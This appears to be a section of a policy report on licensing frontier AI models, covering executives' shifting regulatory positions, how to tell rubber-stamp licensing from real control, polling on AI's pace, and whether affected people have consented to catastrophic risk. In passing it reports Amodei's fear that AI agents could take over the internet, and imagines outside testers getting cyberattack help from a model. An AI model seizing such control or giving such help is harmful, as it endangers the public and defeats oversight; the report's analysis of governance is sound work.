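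Anthropic's position developed differently. In 2023 Amodei told the Senate that models should have to pass safety tests before release. By 2025 Anthropic was supporting laws that mainly required disclosure. In June 2026 Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that disclosure was no longer enough. He wanted mandatory outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He also wanted the government to be able to block or reverse a release that posed an unacceptable risk, and he named the FAA as his model.

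His comparison implies stricter oversight than the draft bill Anthropic later circulated, under which a developer could release a model unless a federal judge stopped it.

In September Amodei went further and called for companies to slow the improvement of their models. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and that the Hugging Face agents had shown what a more capable group might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on the speed of AI self-improvement, and pacing. Amodei still considered stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

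That seems to conflict with a June post by two of his colleagues, Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who wrote that it would be good to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development (Quartz, 2026). The statements are compatible if Anthropic wants governments and companies to be able to slow or pause development together in an emergency but opposes doing so now. A license would not leave the decision about when to slow or pause to Anthropic.

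### Self-interest, changed beliefs or both?

Amodei's September essay can be read as self-interested. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares on the promise of a $30 trillion market. A coordinated slowdown tends to keep competitors in their current positions. Amodei wrote that it would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, also doubted Anthropic's June post, telling Scientific American that he did not think it was "a genuine call to slow down" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*).

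President Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that, if strongly implemented, would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. Part of the answer is that AI leaders have not called for this. Amodei asked for rules that would also bind his competitors, and a company loses much less from a slowdown if everyone else slows down too. But a sincere person would ask for the same rules, since a company that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful one.

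Altman became less keen on licensing between 2023 and 2025, although AI models became much more capable. If his view had depended only on how dangerous AI was, he should have become keener. But the politics had changed. Fortune (2025) observed that the 2025 hearing was all about the geopolitical stakes, which suited OpenAI's plans to expand abroad. He may also have sincerely come to fear bad regulation more, as he told the senators. The public record isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, but it does show that his support for licensing was weak when Congress was least interested in it.

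Amodei's later positions follow the evidence more closely, since he asked for stricter rules as models showed more dangerous behavior. His account of the earlier years is less convincing. He wrote in June 2026 that disclosure had been the right approach because in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. Yet in his 2023 testimony he had asked for compulsory tests. Either position is defensible, but he took the stricter one when there was less evidence. The disclosure rules he preferred in between also happened to burden Anthropic less.

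Both motives are probably at work. An executive can sincerely fear a catastrophe and also prefer the remedy that hurts his company least. Public statements are weak evidence either way because, as Wei and colleagues noted, many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. A better test is whether a company would accept a rule that hurts it in particular, such as a danger limit that its own best model fails or a review by evaluators it did not choose.

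### Why a weak license might still be worth having

Many regulated industries asked for rules too. Leaders of the young American aviation industry lobbied for the Air Commerce Act of 1926, which introduced federal licenses for pilots and certificates for aircraft, because they thought the public would not fly without them. Their self-interest did not make the law a sham. The precedent is weaker for AI, though. Airlines wanted safety partly because a crash would kill their customers. Most victims of an AI catastrophe might never have bought anything from the developer, so its customers would put less pressure on it to make its products safe.

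Defenders also point out that Congress can strengthen a weak license later. Until 1962, companies could sell a new drug if the FDA missed its deadline. Congress then required them to wait for approval, but only 24 years after the original law and after thousands of children, mostly abroad, had been born with severe defects. A license can also become weaker, and companies that have built their business around lenient conditions will resist stricter ones. An AI law that expired after a few years would force Congress to reconsider it, but companies would then lobby over whether the license should exist at all.

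Public records give outsiders some leverage even when officials approve every application. If the application, the test results and the reasons for approval are public, a rival scientist can find an error, a reporter can ask about it and a candidate can campaign on it. A disclosure law such as SB 53 can do some of this, but the penalty for violating it is a fine. Under a licensing law, an incomplete application can delay the launch, which gives the company a reason to complete it on time. The benefit disappears if officials keep these records secret or accept whatever the company sends.

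The last reply is that without a license, the company still makes the decision. Karpf agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, and concluded that the industry should not police itself. Twenty organizations similarly asked Senate leaders, in a letter dated 16 September 2026 and published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), to have the government, "not AI companies", set binding standards and to make independent audits compulsory. Even officials who approve nearly every application could reject one, and a company that knows this may prepare more carefully.

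This reply is persuasive if the license adds to existing controls. At present, California can sue OpenAI, states can pass stricter laws, and injured people can go to court. If Congress replaced those powers with a license that officials never refused, the companies would face less control than they do now. The ARI letter therefore asked for a federal minimum that states could exceed.

### How to tell ratification from control

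An agency's record would eventually show which kind of license it was running. Some signs are visible from outside:

| Sign | Suggests ratification | Suggests real control |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | None, and no applications withdrawn or rewritten | Some, including at least one large company |
| Delays | Approvals always arrive by the planned launch date | Launches move when questions remain |
| Conditions | The company had already announced them | The company opposed them and complied |
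| Testing | The company chooses the tests and the testers | Officials run tests the company has not seen |
| After approval | Incidents lead to a letter | Incidents lead to suspension or new limits |

Counting refusals is the easiest way to judge whether a license only ratifies companies' decisions, but the count is easy to misread. The US court that approves surveillance of suspected foreign agents turned down only 11 of about 34,000 government applications between 1979 and 2012, and critics called it a rubber stamp. In 2013 its presiding judge reported that about a quarter of the applications over three months had changed substantially after the court questioned them. He had a point, since applicants may send a strict authority few bad applications if they know those would fail. But outsiders could not see the changes. An AI agency should therefore publish how often companies withdraw or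 revise an application, and what they changed.

There will also be few applications to learn from. An agency strict enough to refuse a tenth of them would still have about a 12% chance of approving all of the first 20 (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12). At 20 applications a year, a first year without refusals would therefore be weak evidence that the agency only ratifies companies' decisions, but five such years would be strong evidence.

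Delays need similar caution, because an understaffed agency is slow with safe and dangerous models alike. A delay is evidence of control if officials asked for something specific and the company had to supply it. Conditions are better evidence, especially those the company opposed. Officials changed what happened if they made a developer wait until the review ended to use a model internally, despite its objections, but probably not if they only required it to follow its own published framework.

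Independent testing matters most when its results differ from the developer's. Suppose a developer reports that its model resists 99% of attempts to get help with a cyberattack, but the agency's testers succeed in 20% of theirs. An agency that meant to control the risk would hold the release until somebody had explained the difference and fixed the problem. If it averaged the two results, or accepted the developer's figure because the developer had a larger team, the company would still be deciding for itself whether its model was safe.

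## Have the people exposed to the risk agreed to it?

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly, and large majorities say they would support safety reviews before release. But pollsters have asked them about rules, not about how much catastrophic risk they would accept. A vote in November 2026 did not settle the question because it involved many other issues. People outside the United States have had even less say.

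### What Americans tell pollsters

In September 2026, 64% of adults told the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, that AI was developing too fast. Among Democrats, 76% held this view, compared with 54% of Republicans (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026; full split in Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). The result seems fairly stable, since Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives almost the same figure for February.

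Two polls from June 2026 came closer to the question of licensing. Verasight, a polling company, paid for its own survey, *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026). *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) is from the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favors regulation, and its respondents came from online panels that people choose to join.

| Pollster | Dates and sample | Subject of the question | Answers |
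|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September 2026, 2,140 adults | Pace of AI development in the US | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February 2026, US adults | Pace of AI's advance | 63% too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure |
| Verasight | 18–19 June 2026, 1,690 adults | Requiring independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment | 89% support |
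| Verasight | Same poll | Letting the federal government block the release of an AI system found to pose a risk | 80% support |
| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | A formal review, like the one for new drugs, or a light touch | 68% formal review, 20% light touch |
| AI Policy Institute | Same poll | Required or voluntary government review of the most capable models | 65% required, 22% voluntary |

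A power to block risky releases is weaker than a licensing requirement, while the drug comparison is closer to approval regulation. Neither survey question establishes where the limit on risk should be. Every frontier model poses some risk, so a respondent who wanted to block systems "found to pose a risk" might have meant all of them or only the most dangerous.

Americans also disagree about who should decide. When the government and a company differ over safety, 49% of Verasight's respondents would generally give the government the final say, 16% would give it to the company, and 35% were not sure. In December 2025, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters who should oversee AI, and 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president (*Voters say go slow on AI development*). An agency licensing models would therefore start with broad support for its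 task but much less agreement that the agency should be the one doing it.

### How the wording changes the answer

The polls on SB 1047 show how much a pollster's wording can influence the result. In late August 2024, the AI Policy Institute told poll respondents in California that the bill would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophes if they had not taken appropriate precautions. About 70% supported the bill and 13% opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, commissioned a poll that described a new state agency, heavy fines for small startups and companies leaving California. In that poll, 28% supported the bill and 46% opposed it.

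The Chamber's description was the less accurate of the two. Legislators had dropped the new enforcement division by then, and the bill would have covered a startup only if it spent more than $10 million on computing for a single model. But the institute's question left out the costs. Most respondents probably knew little about SB 1047 beyond what the interviewer had just told them, so each poll mainly measured reactions to a short description.

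Poll results also depend on the alternatives offered. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked voters about a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but when the alternative was mandatory safety standards, only 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the standards. Campaigners for and against a ban could each cite one of these results as proof that Americans agree with them.

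Support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across the institute's eight questions. The sponsor favors regulation and may have chosen favorable wording for all eight, but wording alone is unlikely to explain such large majorities, especially since Verasight's poll points the same way. The polls are good evidence that Americans want some compulsory oversight, but they show little about which law Americans would choose after hearing a proper debate.

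### Support for a license is not consent to the risk

One person might support licensing because she expects officials to refuse every dangerous model. Another might support it because he wants new models soon and thinks a review will catch the obvious mistakes. Pollsters would count both as supporters. If the licensing authority then approved a model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, it might have done what he wanted, but she would not have agreed to that risk.

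A Quinnipiac University poll, reported in Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (1 October 2026), asked about making companies meet independent safety standards. According to Elbalad News, an Egyptian outlet, 86% were in favor even if this slowed development. In the same poll, 47% wanted to slow the development of powerful AI so that its safety could be assessed, 30% wanted to pause it, 14% preferred the current pace, and 5% wanted a faster one. A licensing system could nominally meet the demand for safety standards while companies kept releasing models at a pace that 77% had rejected.

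The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 33% of respondents to an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll saw a high risk of human extinction from AI. People sometimes accept high risks, but these respondents had not said they accepted this one.

Other answers suggest that most Americans would tolerate some danger. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) covers a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, yet very few wanted to stop AI completely. Respondents expected medical and scientific breakthroughs and thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. These answers don't show how much risk the public would accept for those benefits.

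A pollster could ask people directly whether they accept the risk, but the question would have to describe the possible harm, its probability, the expected benefits and what would happen if officials refused the license. Even then, the answers might be unreliable. When Verasight asked people whom they trusted more to judge whether a model was safe, the government or Anthropic, 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. People also find it hard to distinguish a 1 in 10,000 chance from a 1 in a million chance, though the first is a hundred times as large.

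Even with better questions, a poll would not establish consent in the ordinary sense. If 80% of a sample accepted a stated risk, the other 20% and everyone who wasn't polled would not have agreed to it. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Los Angeles Times that he did not know where AI would end up and that "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". He cannot refuse the risk individually, though he can vote for people who might refuse it.

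### Did the 2026 election provide a mandate?

Lau and colleagues cited NBC's November exit poll as evidence that voters "appear to have handed lawmakers a mandate" on AI policy. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. It adds that voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers.

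That is strong evidence of concern, but the question did not separate AI from data centers. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that large majorities opposed having a data center in their own community. A law could ban every new data center near a town without limiting what companies may do with the computers they already have. The ballot measures provide a much clearer mandate on where to build data centers than the congressional vote does on how dangerous a model may be.

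Voters were also weighing other issues. Two months earlier, AI ranked last among 13 issues in a poll of 1,502 registered voters. The poll was conducted for an organization launched by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had targeted. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported that voters of both parties nevertheless thought the public, rather than Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide AI's future. The two results are compatible, since people can want a say in a decision without choosing a candidate because of it. In its analysis of the exit polls, CBS News (2026) called the election a referendum on President Trump and emphasized the economy.

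The winners had also promised different things. According to Crowell & Moring, Representative-elect William Lawrence of Michigan called for a pause on AI development, while Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed, also of Michigan, proposed banning superintelligence. Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53, won a seat in the House and wants independently verified safety standards with fines for violations. Someone who supported all three would not have chosen among a pause, a ban and safety standards enforced by fines.

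A party can even win an election when most voters reject its position on AI. Suppose two parties disagree about three issues, including AI licensing, which party A supports and party B opposes. Each person votes for the party they agree with on most of the issues.

| Share of voters | Preferred party on the cost of living | On immigration | On AI licensing | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | A | B | B | B |
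| 20% | B | A | B | B |
| 20% | B | B | A | B |
| 40% | A | A | A | A |

Party B can win an election by 60% to 40% even if 60% of voters prefer party A's position on licensing and on each of the other issues. Political scientists call this the Ostrogorski paradox. Real election results rarely differ this much from voters' views on the issues, but the example shows why a party cannot infer from its victory that voters support each of its policies.

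#### Does representative government require more?

One can reply that this standard is too strict. Few people voted in the 1956 election because of their views on reactor accidents, but the liability law Congress passed the next year was no less democratic. Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that a representative owed them his judgment as well as his work. If Congress needed a separate mandate for every serious risk, it could hardly regulate drugs, dams or aircraft.

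The reply is convincing for Americans. An act of Congress on frontier AI would not need 64% in a poll or a landslide at an election. Polls and elections would still matter, because lawmakers should know what the public fears and voters should be able to punish them for ignoring it. But the argument holds only if representatives actually make the decision, since electing lawmakers who might later make it is not a decision to accept the risk. The first of the five conditions for authorization is therefore that the legislature address the catastrophic risk itself. By early December 2026 Congress had not done so, and AP found no clear consensus on what a law should contain.

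The argument also covers only people who have representatives in the legislature.

### Who is missing?

Of the roughly 8.2 billion people in the world, about 39 million (0.5%) live in California and about 340 million (4%) live in the United States as a whole. If an American model caused a global pandemic or human extinction, about 96% of the people it endangered would have had no vote for the legislature that allowed its release.

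Many democratic theorists think that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Robert Dahl's *After the Revolution?* (1970) discusses this as the principle of affected interests. The idea explains why it seems unfair for a town to put a polluting factory on its border so that the wind carries the smoke to its neighbors. It also seems to give people in Lagos or Jakarta a claim to take part in an American licensing decision.

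There are several objections:

- **It can include too many people.** Robert Nozick gave the example of a woman who chooses among four men who want to marry her. Her choice greatly affects the other three, but they have no right to vote on it. People therefore need a better reason for a say than being affected. Exposure to a serious danger is a good candidate, since the rejected suitors had no right to marry her, while people do have a claim not to be killed.
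- **It may be impossible to tell in advance who is affected.** Robert Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, pointed out that this depends on what the voters decide, and so on who gets to vote. He concluded that everyone who might be affected by any possible decision should be included, which could mean giving the whole world a vote on almost everything. That is unworkable for a local parking rule. For extinction it is less strange, because everyone really is exposed.
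- **Other theorists would include only people whom the law binds.** On this view, Americans should choose American law because they must obey it. A farmer in Kenya would not have to apply for a license or pay a fine. But this makes the developer's claim to a say stronger than the claim of someone its model might kill, which is hard to justify when the law's main purpose is to prevent deaths.
- **People have different amounts at stake.** Americans may gain more jobs and tax revenue from frontier AI than foreigners do, so they may deserve more influence over the benefits. This does not justify excluding foreigners from a decision about a danger that they share equally.

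People exposed to a risk can have a say in the decision without having an equal vote. Under the Espoo Convention of 1991, governments must notify and consult neighboring countries before approving projects, such as nuclear plants, that are likely to cause significant environmental harm across a border. The neighbors can object but cannot veto the project. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it. A similar rule for AI would have to include more than neighboring countries, and officials would need to withhold details that could help an attacker.

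An American license can therefore give a risk democratic legitimacy among Americans but much less among everyone else. Foreign governments could ban an American chatbot, but a ban would not protect their people from a pathogen that someone made with the chatbot elsewhere. A license that made the model safer would still be better for foreigners than no license.

#### People who do not exist yet

Nobody can ask future people whether they accept a risk. They might want today's generation to develop medicines that would save their lives, but they would also want to inherit a habitable world. Who will exist also depends partly on what people decide now, so a policy can make the future worse without making any particular person worse off than they would otherwise have been. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

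Extinction makes the problem harder because some philosophers think that preventing billions of possible lives would be an enormous loss, while others doubt that people who are never born can lose anything. A legislature can act cautiously without settling this, because extinction would also kill everyone alive. But its view of the question could affect how much it would pay to reduce an already small risk.

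Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner who speaks for future people. Under a 2015 law, the commissioner can review how public bodies consider long-term interests and can make recommendations, but cannot block decisions. An AI licensing board could have a similar advocate, who might notice if the board gave too much weight to next year's profits. The advocate would make the board consider future people's interests, but an official appointed by living people cannot consent for people who do not yet exist.

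### Could other countries share the decision?

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposed an international organization that would certify countries rather than companies or models. The organization would set minimum standards and audit whether each government enforced them. Certified countries would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, which would give governments an economic reason to join. The proposal draws on aviation, where an international body audits national safety regulators and countries can restrict airlines based in countries with poor oversight.

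Such a system would let other governments help write the rules that American regulators had to enforce. It could also address the combined risk from all countries, which no national regulator can control. If ten countries each allowed an independent 0.1% chance of global catastrophe per decade, everyone would face a total risk of about 1% per decade, although each country's voters had approved only a tenth of it. A treaty could cap the total and divide it among the countries.

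Certification alone would show only that a country had an adequate regulator. If the standards contained no risk limit, each government could still set its own limit. If governments had equal votes, Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, would have the same weight as India, with more than 1.4 billion. A treaty also gives people little say if they cannot remove the government that signed it.

American voters are divided on whether to share control of AI with other countries. Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* (2026) reports a May poll of 1,002 registered voters in which 6 in 10 Democrats favored coordination and 6 in 10 Republicans favored acting independently. But when the AI Policy Institute asked about coordinating with allies, the gap between the parties was only six points. Voters may be more willing to share decisions with Britain or Japan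 than with China, but an agreement without China would leave out one of the leading developers.

### Can a citizens' assembly decide?

A citizens' assembly is a group of people, usually chosen by lottery, who hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. Ireland used one in 2016 and 2017 to consider its constitutional restrictions on abortion. The assembly's 99 members recommended major changes. Parliament then held a referendum, and in 2018 about 66% of voters agreed to remove the restrictions.

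The assembly helped because its members could spend several weekends on a difficult subject and did not have to seek reelection. But voters made the final decision. An assembly on AI could hear from developers, critics and risk experts, then recommend how much danger a licensing authority should allow. Its recommendation would be much better evidence of informed opinion than a ten-minute poll.

Governments and companies have tried public deliberation on AI, but mostly on easier questions than whether to accept a catastrophic risk. In 2024, 60 randomly chosen people in Belgium discussed what they wanted from European AI policy. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained a model to follow the results. The participants influenced how the model would behave but did not decide whether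 it was safe enough to release.

A global assembly could include people whom Congress leaves out. Before the 2021 climate conference in Glasgow, organizers used a lottery to bring together 100 people from around the world. If an AI assembly chose 100 people at random from the world's population, it would have about four Americans and probably no Californian. That would be fair to the 96% of people who live outside the United States, though the governments of countries that host AI companies might ignore the assembly's advice. The people who were not selected would still not have agreed to the risk, so an assembly could make a decision more legitimate only by advising institutions accountable to them.

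Whoever organized the assembly would also have considerable influence over its answer. A company that chose the experts and asked only how to distribute AI's benefits would probably get a different answer from one that first asked whether to build the model. A public body should therefore work with people from several sides of the debate to choose the evidence, and should let the assembly recommend a refusal.

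### What would count as "strong public buy-in"?

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence. Its signatories, including Yoshua Bengio, wanted the ban to last until there was both "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably. Scientific consensus alone would therefore not be enough to lift the ban.

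The statement did not define the public or specify how to measure its support. A 60% result in an American poll would be a weak basis for lifting a worldwide ban. The institute's own survey, described in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), was also limited to one country. It was based on interviews with 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, and could measure their country's opinion but not provide the agreement of people elsewhere.

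A treaty could make the condition more precise, for example by keeping the ban until national legislatures representing at least two-thirds of the world's population had voted to lift it, after public hearings and advice from citizens' assemblies. India and China together have about 35% of the world's people, so they could keep the ban even if every other country wanted to end it. People under governments they cannot remove would still lack a real say, and some democracies would be outvoted. But far more of the people exposed to the danger would be represented in the decision than if Congress or California decided alone.

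The statement's conditions apply to superintelligence, so they would not stop a company from releasing a less capable model that could help someone start a pandemic. Lawmakers could require public buy-in for those models too. Asking the whole world about each release would be unworkable. It would be more practical to seek agreement on a limit for the total risk and let regulators apply it to individual models.
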